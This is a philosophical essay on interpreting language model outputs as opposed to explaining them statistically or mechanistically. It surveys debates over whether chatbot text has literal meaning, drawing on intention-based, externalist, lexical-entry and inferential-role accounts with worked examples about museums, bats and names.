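# Interpreting the meaning of language model outputs beyond their statistical explanation

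## What it is to interpret an output rather than explain it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. When someone types a question, the program adds an answer one word or part of a word at a time, and the result usually reads like something a person wrote. Explaining that answer means finding out what caused those words to appear, whether the text developers used for training or the calculations inside the program. Interpreting it means working out what the words say and whether anyone (the model, its makers, or a character it plays) believes or intends what they say. Philosophers and engineers disagree about how far explaining an answer helps to interpret it, partly because some of them treat the two as the same task.

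### How a model produces text

The program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, identifies the parts of the process that he expects to remain as designs change. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, and tokens that occur in similar surroundings get similar lists. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each one, a mechanism called attention compares a token with others in the sequence and adjusts its numbers accordingly, so "play" gets different numbers in "the children play" and "theatrical play". The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation.

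After the last layer, as *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) sets out, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, each an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

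P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training. Developers give the model real text, hide the next token, and compare the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true token, which is about 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and about 4.6 for 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over billions of words. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, had 175 billion such weights, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026).

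A neural network learns a function that yields probabilities even for word sequences that never occurred in its training text. Older systems, called n-gram models, worked roughly like a giant table of word counts, which became too large as the sequences got longer. Schüle notes that with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a model of ten-word sequences could need 10⁵⁰ separate numbers, so builders typically looked back only about three words.

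Companies then train the model a second time on people's judgements of its answers, which shifts the weights towards answers people prefer. Schüle thinks this adjusts the output but leaves the model's internal representation of language largely unchanged. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, think it changes what the system is for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its manufacturer reworked it for play. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because there is little sign that the company reworked it for that use. Developers rework language models to answer questions, so answering questions is one of the models' functions. Both claims can be right, since one is about representation and the other is about function. But tools have functions too, so having the function of answering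 questions does not show that a system means its answers.

### One answer, three accounts

Suppose a visitor asks a chatbot whether the local museum is open on Mondays, and the chatbot replies, "No, the museum is closed on Mondays." Why did it give that answer?

A statistical explanation cites the training text. Suppose a model is asked whether a museum is open on Mondays and has so far written "No, the museum is". The token "closed" might then have a probability of 0.9, because many museums close on Mondays and a great deal of writing mentions it. This explanation supports two predictions that are easy to test. If we run the model a hundred times from that point, sampling directly from its probabilities, about ninety runs will continue with "closed". If we ask about a museum that does open on Mondays but that hardly anyone has written about, the model will probably give the same answer,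 which will be wrong. The 0.9 is the probability of a word, so it doesn't mean there is a 90 per cent chance that the museum is closed. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) warns that choices in training and sampling alter what a model's output probabilities can plausibly mean.

Grzankowski and colleagues also object to explanations of this kind by comparing a system trained to answer baseball questions with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that fact alone cannot explain why the baseball system can name the pitchers of the 1970s but does very badly on questions about whisking an egg. The objection is sound against an explanation that mentions only next-token prediction, but not against a statistical explanation that also specifies the training text.

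A mechanistic explanation identifies the activations inside the model that led to a word. Suppose a model writes that a museum is "closed" on Monday. There are at least two possible explanations. The model may have combined "museum" and "Monday" and relied on what is usual for museums, or some activation may have carried information about this particular museum. The output probabilities could be identical in both cases, so researchers test an explanation by changing an internal state and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

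*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) takes as its benchmark an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues ran in 2025 on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature (a pattern in the activations associated with a concept) for Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas interpretation had been wrong, the swap should have failed. Šekrst and Geld point out the test's limits. The features belong to a substitute network trained to imitate the original, and only the effect of the swap is observed in the original. Analyzing even a single prompt this way also takes a great deal of human effort. A similar test on the museum answer would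 alter the internal state associated with the museum's name. If the reply stayed the same, that would be some evidence that the model was answering about museums in general.

An interpretation starts from the sentence. The chatbot's reply means that the museum the visitor asked about does not normally admit people on Mondays. Someone who understands this can check whether it is true by reading the notice on the museum's door, and can see that it contradicts "the museum opens daily". They can also ask what believing it would involve. A person who believed it and wanted to see the collection would plan for another day, and would be surprised to find a queue outside on Monday morning. If the model has a state that works like that belief, then a three-day itinerary it writes should not include a museum visit on the Monday, even though the itinerary may share hardly any words with the original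 reply. A reader who attributes the belief to the model can therefore predict its output on other tasks, and can test the attribution by setting those tasks. A failed prediction would be evidence against the belief but would not change what the sentence means.

A human case shows that all three accounts can be true together. A clerk at a museum's desk told a caller that the museum is closed on Mondays. He had given the same reply forty times that week and gave it out of habit. Certain neurons also fired and moved his tongue. Nobody thinks that the habit or the neurons cancel what he told the caller. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the name "Redescription Fallacy" for the idea that a system cannot have some capacity because its workings are merely statistics, linear algebra, or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because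 it is a collection of hammers that strike strings. The label is useful, but it only removes a bad argument against the capacity and does not show that a system has it.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) observes that someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants a justification rather than the chain of activations. The museum's visitor would presumably like to hear about published opening hours. *Noosemia* (2025) separates the question of how a response came about from the question of why, and holds that in a language model the "why" comes down to regularities in the training data and the optimisation process, with no genuine intention behind it. If that is right, an interpreter has no belief or intention to find. The sentence would still mean that the museum is closed on Mondays, and the visitor could still check that against the notice on the door.

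The contrast between explaining and interpreting is older than computing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008), the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) argued in an 1894 essay that the natural sciences should explain events by causal laws, while the humanities and social sciences should understand what human actions and works mean. *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI* (Demichelis, 2024) illustrates the distinction with a castle, whose construction and materials one can explain without understanding why its builders wanted it in that place at that time. Dilthey did not draw the line very sharply, and he left room for causal explanation in psychology and economics. By 1900 he had also decided that introspection is not enough, and that people understand even themselves through what they have said and done, set in its historical context. This approach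 suits an interpreter of machine text, who has little besides the text to go on. But everything Dilthey studied expressed a human life, so he did not face the difficulty of interpreting text that does not.

### What a sentence says and what a speaker means

The literal meaning of a sentence is what it says by the conventions of its language in a given context. The conventions of English determine what "closed on Mondays" means, and the visitor's question determines which museum it refers to. A proposition is what a sentence says is the case. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief. A propositional attitude is a state such as belief, desire or intention directed at a proposition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, to believe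 that the earth moves is to have a belief about the earth, and the content of the belief is the proposition that it moves. People can have different attitudes about the same matter, as when the visitor hopes that the museum opens on Mondays and the clerk believes that it does not. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends describing AI systems in terms of such attitudes, but allows that psychological principles that hold for human beliefs may not hold for a machine's.

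What a person means by a sentence is a further question, which the British philosopher Paul Grice answered in terms of intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates his analysis with a driver who, at night, flashes her headlights at you. She intends you to believe that your own lights are off, to recognise that intention, and to believe her partly because you recognise it. Grice thought the last condition necessary because of cases like Herod's. When Herod presented Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wanted her to believe that John was dead, and no doubt wanted her to see that he wanted it. But he did not *mean* that John was dead, because the sight of the head was enough to convince her.

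A speaker can also mean more than the sentence literally means. Suppose a driver remarks that she is low on petrol, and a passer-by mentions a station around the corner. He has not said that the station is open, but she may infer that he thinks so, because mentioning it would otherwise be pointless. He can cancel the suggestion by adding that he does not know whether it is open. Similarly, the museum clerk who says "we're closed on Mondays" may mean that the caller should try Tuesday. A reader can draw the same conclusion from the chatbot's reply, but it is a separate question whether there is any intention behind the reply for the reader to recognise.

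When a machine produces the text, literal meaning can differ from speaker meaning, with serious results. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) report in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and Israeli police arrested him after translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew. The Hebrew words could mislead people because they had a literal meaning, even though nobody had meant it.

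### Whether a statistical origin leaves the words without meaning

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" introduced the debate's best-known phrase. The paper discussed the risks of ever larger language models, with early systems such as BERT and GPT-3 as its examples. It called such a model a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance) because it was "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability, without reference to meaning. Bender and colleagues reasoned that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that training text supplies only the forms. Human readers cannot help imagining whoever wrote the words and what that person takes for granted, even when there is no such person. On this view, readers themselves supply the coherence they find in machine text. Part of the argument was that training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.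 Developers now train chatbots on human feedback, which at least complicates that claim, though a record of which replies people preferred is not obviously a sharing of thoughts either.

The fact that statistics produced an output does not show that the output means nothing, though the popular version of the claim assumes it does. Suppose a box holds printed cards, some reading "The museum is closed on Mondays" and the rest "The museum is open on Mondays", and you draw one blind. Chance picked the card, but anyone who reads English can understand it and check whether it is true. An objector can fairly answer that the cards mean something because a person wrote them, but that argument rests on a premise about where meaning comes from, which the popular version omits.

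Several premises could fill the gap. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) proposes that words have meaning on an occasion only through intentions of a kind that models lack. Bender and colleagues propose that form alone gives no access to meaning. In the 1980s the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer has syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols are about), and that syntax alone is never enough for semantics. His example was a man in a room who follows a manual to arrange Chinese characters into convincing replies but understands no Chinese. In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) replies that the gap between syntax and semantics is artificial, since even a program that follows rules must identify each symbol as the symbol it is, which already takes some minimal semantic content. This reply seems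 too weak, because a program could pick out the mark "museum" wherever it occurs without connecting it to museums. Havlík makes a better point when he says that neural networks now recognise faces and pictures, which Searle tied to the biology of brains. But Searle meant his argument to hold for any digital computer, however well it performs.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that research on the insides of models makes it "increasingly untenable" to see their statistics as shallow, a mere tally of which words occur together, like an enormous n-gram model. The Dallas experiment is a small example of this evidence, since a table of word counts contains no separate state for Texas that anyone could swap for California. This should not be very surprising, because representing the world could be an efficient way to predict what people write about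 it, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists "just next-token predictors" among its misconceptions, while granting that current models do predict next tokens.

The claim that models are shallow is about how they work, so experiments can refute it. The premises about intention and form concern what meaning requires. Experiments on activations may provide evidence about whether a model meets that requirement, but they cannot determine what the requirement is.

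Anyone interpreting the museum answer has to settle several questions that the probabilities leave open before it is clear how much they can claim. One is whether the chatbot's words get their meaning from somebody's intention, the habits of English speakers, or the history that connects words with things. Another is whose belief, if anyone's, the answer could express, the trained network's or that of the assistant character whose voice it presents. The interpreter also has to establish what the text says, and whether "it opens Tuesday to Sunday" would have said the same. If they look inside the model, they need a way to put activations into words and a way to test whether those words are true of the model. If the model writes out reasons before its answer or explains itself afterwards, they have to judge how reliable that text is as a report. Reader and model may also lack the community,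 common past and remembered conversation that two people at a museum desk can rely on, and a good interpretation has to allow for that.

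## Choosing what gives the words their meaning

The previous section assumed that "No, the museum is closed on Mondays" means the same thing from a chatbot as it would in a guidebook. The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning and that readers supply whatever meaning they find there. An interpreter needs a reply to this argument, or at least a way to work if it is correct. Their opponents trace meaning to different sources, such as the conventions of English, the history of each word, or the relations among words, so they sometimes disagree with each other about what an output means.

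### The argument from intention

The argument has two premises. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and language models have no such intentions. If both premises are true, the outputs mean nothing.

The case for the first premise starts from sentences whose meaning English alone doesn't settle. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the animal, and says the sentence. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so her listeners take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, and they infer that her intention settled what "bat" meant. They allow an exception for someone who repeats an overheard remark without knowing which kind of bat it was about, where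 the first speaker's intention determines the meaning.

Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," most readers will take "she" to be Maya, but if they know that Sita needs her red glasses to see distant things, they will probably take it to be Sita. If Malik is five and measures 130 cm, "Malik is quite tall" is true compared with other boys his age, who average 102 to 109 cm, but false compared with people in general. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada, but in Britain it may be about a car. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, English permits several readings in each case, and the speaker's intention determines which one applies.

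They think even unambiguous sentences depend on the producer's beliefs and intentions, because sounds and marks have no meaning of their own. The same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and in their view only those beliefs and intentions can connect this use of them with the conventions of English. They do not claim that speakers can mean whatever they like. Sita cannot use "boot" for part of a car in Toronto, where she has no reason to expect anyone to understand her. Nor do they require conscious deliberation. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and if the animal concept leads her to speak, that connection is already an implicit intention.

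Two well-known stories make similar arguments. In 1982 the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined someone walking on a beach who finds a stanza of Wordsworth in the sand. A wave washes up and recedes, leaving the next stanza. They argued that if the walker decides the sea made the marks by accident, then the marks only resemble words. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very clever octopus that taps an underwater cable carrying messages between two people on separate islands. The octopus learns the patterns in the messages without ever seeing what they are about, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander reports an attacking bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no idea what to say. Bender and Koller concluded that a system that learns from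 linguistic form alone cannot learn meaning.

A language model is more like the octopus than the waves, because people's use of words shaped it, so the wave story applies less to chatbots than it might seem to. The octopus story includes a prediction about performance, and chatbots now answer questions about improvised tools fluently, although Bender and Koller could reply that fluency was never the issue. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even someone who borrows a word from other people has to be using one word rather than another. Their argument does not rely on the octopus's lack of contact with bears. Contact with a thing cannot be a general requirement for referring to it, because people can talk about Aristotle without having met him.

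### Whether models lack the intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for their second premise. First, the tokens that a program cuts text into need not match units of meaning. A common method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that occur often, so "ee" is likely to become a token and "aa" is not. Each token then gets a number and a vector (a list of numbers), and the vector for "bat" is the same whether the text is about animals or baseball. They add that a network of the same design can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in the design shows that its vectors represent language. Finally, models are trained to predict tokens, so they think any implicit beliefs a model has are about which tokens go together.

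The claim about "bat" is true only of the input, because attention then adjusts the vector to its context, just as it gives "play" different numbers for children and for theatres. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, contrasts these contextual vectors with those of Word2vec, an older system that gave "bank" a single vector for rivers and finance alike. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the new vector is a weighted sum of the vectors in the surrounding text:

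zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (V xⱼ), where the weights aᵢⱼ come from the products (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the vector of the token being updated, each xⱼ is a vector that contributes to its new value, and Q, K and V are grids of numbers that training adjusts. A further step makes the weights add up to 1. A simplified example leaves out Q, K and V and gives each vector only two numbers, the first for animals and the second for sport. "Bat" starts as (1, 1), "cave" as (2, 0) and "ball" as (0, 2). If "bat" and the other word each have a weight of one half, "bat" becomes (1.5, 0.5) in a text about a cave and (0.5, 1.5) in a text about a ball.

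There is evidence that trained models use this ability to separate the senses of words. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, call the evidence strong and cite studies by Coenen and colleagues (2019) and Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021). Both studies examined BERT, an early model in which the words on either side of a token affect its vector. In most chatbots, only the earlier text does. If "A bat is stuck in the window" opens a conversation with one of these chatbots, the vector for "bat" reflects almost no context, because "window" comes after it. An earlier question about flying mammals would provide plenty of context. The contextual vector therefore answers the objection in most conversations, though not in every sentence.

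A more recent paper, *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), counts against the broader claim that encoding text as tokens destroys information about what the text is for. Kwon tested whether a model's internal states carry information about what a user wants. Someone who shares a finished project, for example, may want recognition or an evaluation. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could tell the two apart in six models from four families, and the wording of the messages did not explain the result. This suggests that later layers can recover from context what a token's number leaves out, though three of the six models did not act on the difference by default. The paper is a single-author preprint, and it concerns the user's intention rather than any intention of the model's.

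People also have to recover words from units that do not match them. Stone and Stojnić point out that "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound the same, so a listener has to work out where the words begin and end.

The second premise is open to doubt. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. A model with one state for "bat" the animal and another for "bat" the equipment, each leading to different words, has something close to what they describe in Sita. They can reply that the model's states represent which words occur together, whereas Sita's concepts represent bats. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on a theory of what makes a state represent bats, and the fact that "bat" starts out as one vector does not provide one.

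A different reason for doubting that models have communicative intentions seems stronger. Stone and Stojnić share this doubt, though they think chatbot text is meaningful. Training a chatbot on human raters' preferences is not guaranteed to consistently favour text that expresses one particular proposition over text that expresses another. The raters might even prefer certain words whatever they mean in context. A chatbot trained this way could produce many useful sentences without intending to communicate anything.

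Random sampling is weaker evidence that a model's words lack meaning than Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest. They point out that a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, so a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question, whereas the different ways Sita could give directions all express the same belief. But an engineer can set the temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses the most probable token, and nobody on either side of the debate thinks this would give the words a meaning they lacked before. The inconsistency is better evidence about whether a model has stable beliefs, which the next section covers.

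### Meaning without an intention

Stone and Stojnić present the debate as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot text is meaningful, text is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that chatbot text is meaningful. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, treat ChatGPT as a full linguistic and cognitive agent, and so reject the claim that it has no intentions. Stone and Stojnić reject the claim that meaning requires intentions, for people as well as machines.

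Stone and Stojnić's best evidence is slips of the tongue. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake. Her answer is false and she loses the point. She never intended to say "rats", but the word still meant rats. In psychologists' models of speech production, several entries in a mental dictionary become active and one is selected. This selection is automatic and sometimes goes wrong. Stone and Stojnić hold that the selected entry determines which word the speaker has used, and that the conventions of the language determine what it means.

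This account also handles Sita's mistake about the window. The entry for the animal won, so she said something false. Her case therefore gives no reason to prefer intentions to dictionary entries, and the contestant's case gives a reason to prefer the entries. Another of their cases is less convincing. A doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but accidentally texts it to a nurse, who tests a patient at four. They say it would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the text had no meaning. They are right, but the doctor did intend the words to mean something, since he was reminding his child about a school test. The case shows that a text can mean something to a reader its author never had in mind, and most defenders of intentions could accept that.

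A dictionary entry also needs to belong to the right word. English has two words spelled "racket". One came from Arabic through French and Latin names for games, and the other began as an imitation of noise. According to Stone and Stojnić, two people use the same word if their entries trace back to the same coining. During training, a model's vectors for "racket" when it appears near "tennis" and "serve" move away from its vectors for "racket" when it appears near "din" and "banging", because the separation improves its predictions. The model then has something like two entries, each with a history that runs back through the training text to the speakers who wrote it. Waves have no entries, so the marks they leave on a beach are not words. Stone and Stojnić agree with Knapp and Michaels about this, but they don't require an author's intention.

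They compare a chatbot with a chess program. We count the program's outputs as chess moves because it was built to play by the rules, even though it does not intend to follow them. The comparison is useful, but chess is an easy case because the rules and the position completely determine what a move is, while English sentences often have two possible readings.

Stone and Stojnić therefore argue that English has more rules than people suppose. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him," "him" is Phil if the second half reports a result of the first, but Stanley if it reports a parallel event. They think grammar enforces these choices, and their evidence is a sentence that people find defective: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." It would be charitable to take "her" as Thatcher, but listeners hear a mistaken reference to Reagan, even if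 the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher. If a speaker's intentions determined what pronouns refer to, that explanation should have repaired the sentence.

The same approach could apply to the red glasses. If the second sentence explains how Sita managed to see so far, then "she" is Sita. The rules link each relation between sentences to a reading of the pronoun, but something still has to determine which relation holds. For a person, that could be the thought behind the words. For a chatbot, it would have to be a difference in the internal process that produced the text, and nobody has shown that there is always such a difference. Stone and Stojnić have a good reply to the claim that every output is meaningless, but they have not shown that every output has exactly one meaning.

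### Names and their histories

Names are a good test of whether a system that knows little about the world can still use words with their usual meaning. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) discuss someone whose only belief about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is false. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version, a student called Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats the claim to her teacher. The proof was Kurt Gödel's, so the claim is false, but it is still about Peano because Lucy got the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's "Peano" would refer to Peano in the same way if the model belonged to that community.

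Mandelkern and Linzen's view is a form of externalism, on which what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the user's head. Externalists often imagine a planet like ours except that another chemical, XYZ, fills its lakes and taps. People there draw the same conclusions from the word "water" as we do, but they are talking about XYZ. If that is right, a model cannot learn what "water" refers to from the relations among words alone. Mandelkern and Linzen think it doesn't need to, because its training text consists of words that already have a history of use.

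An obvious objection comes from Saul Kripke, whose work on names the externalists build on. He held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you are no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention must be very slight. Lucy might intend "Peano" to refer to whoever proved arithmetic incomplete, and she would still refer to Peano. She needs at most a general intention to use words as her community does, and they know of no clear argument that a model could not have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention would not determine which of two words spelled "bat" is meant. They also think that Lucy would need a new concept if she later named an aardvark "Peano", and that a model has no concepts of either kind.

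Stone and Stojnić reject Kripke's description of the case. They hold that the aardvark's name is a new word with an old spelling, which is why "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" cannot be about the emperor and the aardvark at once. The names differ because they are separate lexical entries, each with its own origin, and this requires no intention to defer to anyone. On this view, a model that writes "Napoleon" in a paragraph about Waterloo has produced the emperor's name unless the conversation has introduced an aardvark.

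Mandelkern and Linzen face a more serious difficulty with the idea of belonging to a community. A model's only contact with English speakers is through text and their ratings of its answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* warns against making the conditions for membership trivial. If learning from a community's text were enough, a simple table of word counts would belong too. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, also argues that a word's history does not in general ground what it refers to. The history of "water" may explain why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, but would not by itself explain why a given use of the word refers to anything.

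In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) drop the membership requirement. They think theories of meaning have relied too heavily on human speakers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote the book's principle that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. If most of the information filed under "Peano" comes ultimately from Peano, the name denotes him, even if some of the information is false.

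The best objection to this principle is about shared names. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the main source of what a model learned under that name, the model would be referring to the boxer even when it told some other Muhammad his credit score. Contextual vectors suggest a reply, since the model's internal state for the name will differ between a text about credit and one about boxing. But *Making AI Intelligible* rejects the idea that internal computation determines reference, so it may not be able to use this reply. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that most effects do not represent their causes. Mud on a boot, for example, does not refer to the field it came from.

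Cappelen and Dever have since defended a further claim that may help them. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) argues that history settles what our names refer to only because of contingent facts about us. We judge that what a name refers to depends on the origin of a chain of uses, and we let experts correct us. Names would work differently in the language of a community that ignored history and experts. If so, interpreting a chatbot's text depends partly on which community's practices apply to it. Readers who check a claim about Peano against his biography are already applying their own community's practices.

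Their next contribution, "A Hyper-Externalist Manifesto for LLMs", is a chapter in *Communicating with AI*, an open-access collection that Oxford University Press scheduled for the end of September 2026. The same book includes Hattiangadi and Schoubye's paper. Judging by their titles, none of the other chapters is a reply to it, but several concern the same problem. One of these, by Fintan Mallory, describes language models as stochastic measuring devices. On that description, a chatbot's output might be more like an instrument reading than an assertion.

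### Copies and newly coined names

A photocopy of a book is meaningful even though the photocopier intends nothing. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) begin by defending the idea that language models are similar. Even a model's new sentences, they argue, can inherit meaning from the human text it learned from. An automatic sign at a railway station gets its meaning from its designers, who decided what it would say about a late train. A chatbot's words cannot get their meaning that way, because nobody at its developer decided what it would say about the museum.

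Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopier preserves the meaning of a page because it leaves the text almost unchanged, which a language model does not do. They also imagine a community whose language, English*, has exactly the same sentences as English but with wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's text would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. They conclude that models are sensitive to the statistics of text and not to whether it is intelligible. This seems right about what a model can detect, but it does not show that the outputs have no inherited meaning. An externalist would expect the two models' words to differ in meaning despite their identical weights, just as "water" differs in meaning on the two planets.

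The idea of derived meaning is harder to apply to names that a model makes up. Stone and Stojnić describe a task in which Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to give a real historical figure a new name and state facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't inherit that reference from earlier text because none used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald take this as a reason to think that GPT-4 intended to refer to him. The user's intention does not easily explain the reference, since the user did not choose Robespierre and a randomly generated prompt could have led to the same text.

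Stone and Stojnić imagine a friend who plays the same game. He means to describe Paul Barras, another revolutionary, but misremembers and gives facts about Robespierre instead. They think his text is still about Robespierre, because it fits Robespierre. This example is less certain than the one about the rats, since some people would say that the friend said several false things about Barras. Fit also cannot determine what a speaker is talking about in every case, because Lucy was talking about Peano even though "the man who proved arithmetic incomplete" fits Gödel. Fit may be enough when a description introduces a new name, as it did in GPT-4's text.

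Grindrod applies two theories of language on which machines that coin names deserve less credit. He argues that philosophers should have been asking whether models meet the conditions for using an existing language, rather than the conditions for having meaningful thoughts. One of the theories, from Gareth Evans, distinguishes the people who keep a name attached to its bearer from the people who pick it up from them. On this theory, a model can use "Peano" meaningfully but cannot sustain a naming practice. No one would therefore sustain the name "Marion Starlight" until a human reader took it up.

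The other theory, Ruth Millikan's, explains what a thing is for by why it has been reproduced. Hearts thump and pump blood, but there are still hearts because they pump blood, so pumping is their function. Similarly, people still say "closed" because enough listeners have learned from the word that something was closed. A chatbot that produces "closed" adds another copy of the word. If the features of past use that kept people saying the word also explain why the chatbot produced it, the copy can have the word's ordinary function whether or not the chatbot has thoughts.

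But simpler programs copy words too. An n-gram model that looks back only one word might produce "the bat is closed on Mondays". Does that string mean anything? The blog post *LLMs and meaning (again)* quotes the defence that such a model captures only rudimentary facts about why people reproduced a word, while a language model captures far more. The blogger objects that impressive outputs do not show that a model's hidden states represent meaning. Studies of the hidden states themselves, like the two on BERT, partly answer this objection. But they do not establish how much a system must capture before the words it copies have meaning, and on Millikan's theory this may be a matter of degree.

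### The relations among words, and feedback from people

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied to Bender and Koller in 2022 by denying that meaning always requires a link to things. They hold that a word gets its meaning from the role its concept plays in reasoning. For example, someone who grasps "and" will infer "it is Monday" from "it is Monday and the museum is closed". Models can learn such relations from text, and even Mandelkern and Linzen agree that they should be able to. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy also reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position, which looks for meaning inside the mind.

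Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow the rules for "and". An AND gate is on only when both of its inputs are on, just as a conjunction is true only when both of its parts are true. The pattern becomes a rule about propositions only if its parts already express propositions, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. This objection works well against a word with a simple pattern. But "bat" is related to thousands of other words, such as "cave" and "wings", and far fewer things fit a pattern that large. Even so, "water" has the same pattern on both planets but refers to a different liquid on each. Roles may be enough to separate the two kinds of bat, but they cannot by themselves determine what a word refers to.

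Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that some models have a link to the world, particularly those that developers tune on human feedback. People approve of an answer partly because it is true, so the facts have some influence on which internal states survive training. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* adds that a theory of representation may need a standard of correctness, which feedback might supply but a causal link through text does not. However, Stone and Stojnić report that human raters often prefer a convincing answer that agrees with a mistaken user. A model that learns from these raters may track approval rather than truth when the two differ. Grindrod finds it implausible that language models have meaningful mental states of their own, and thinks their outputs can have meaning without such states.

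### Choosing a reading without an intention

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, people can still learn from chatbots. They borrow an example from Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like a sentence. Suppose Sita finds a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". She will read it as a sentence, and one of her two concepts of a bat will come to mind. In effect she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it, though if pressed she will agree that it means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the term "ersatz meaning" for the meaning a reader attributes under this pretence. Attributing it doesn't require "linguistic pareidolia", which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes as the impression of a mind behind fluent text, much like the impression of a face in a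 cloud.

A reader who is pretending still needs a way to choose among interpretations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye propose choosing, other things being equal, the one with the greatest expected epistemic benefit for the reader, such as true beliefs or new knowledge. Suppose you ask whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." The answer is relevant and you may learn something if "bat" means the animal, but it is obviously false if "bat" means the sports equipment. Under their rule, you would therefore choose the animal, even though they think there is no fact about what "bat" means in that answer.

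Their treatment of "tall" does not fit easily with this. They say that when a model outputs "Malik is quite tall", the comparison class remains open unless the model is relying on something the user wrote. But the question about flying mammals narrows "bat" at least as much as a question about five-year-olds would narrow "tall". If a user's words can settle the meaning of "bat", it is hard to see why they cannot also settle the comparison class for "tall". Nearly everything a chatbot produces is a reply to someone, so it usually has a user's words to rely on.

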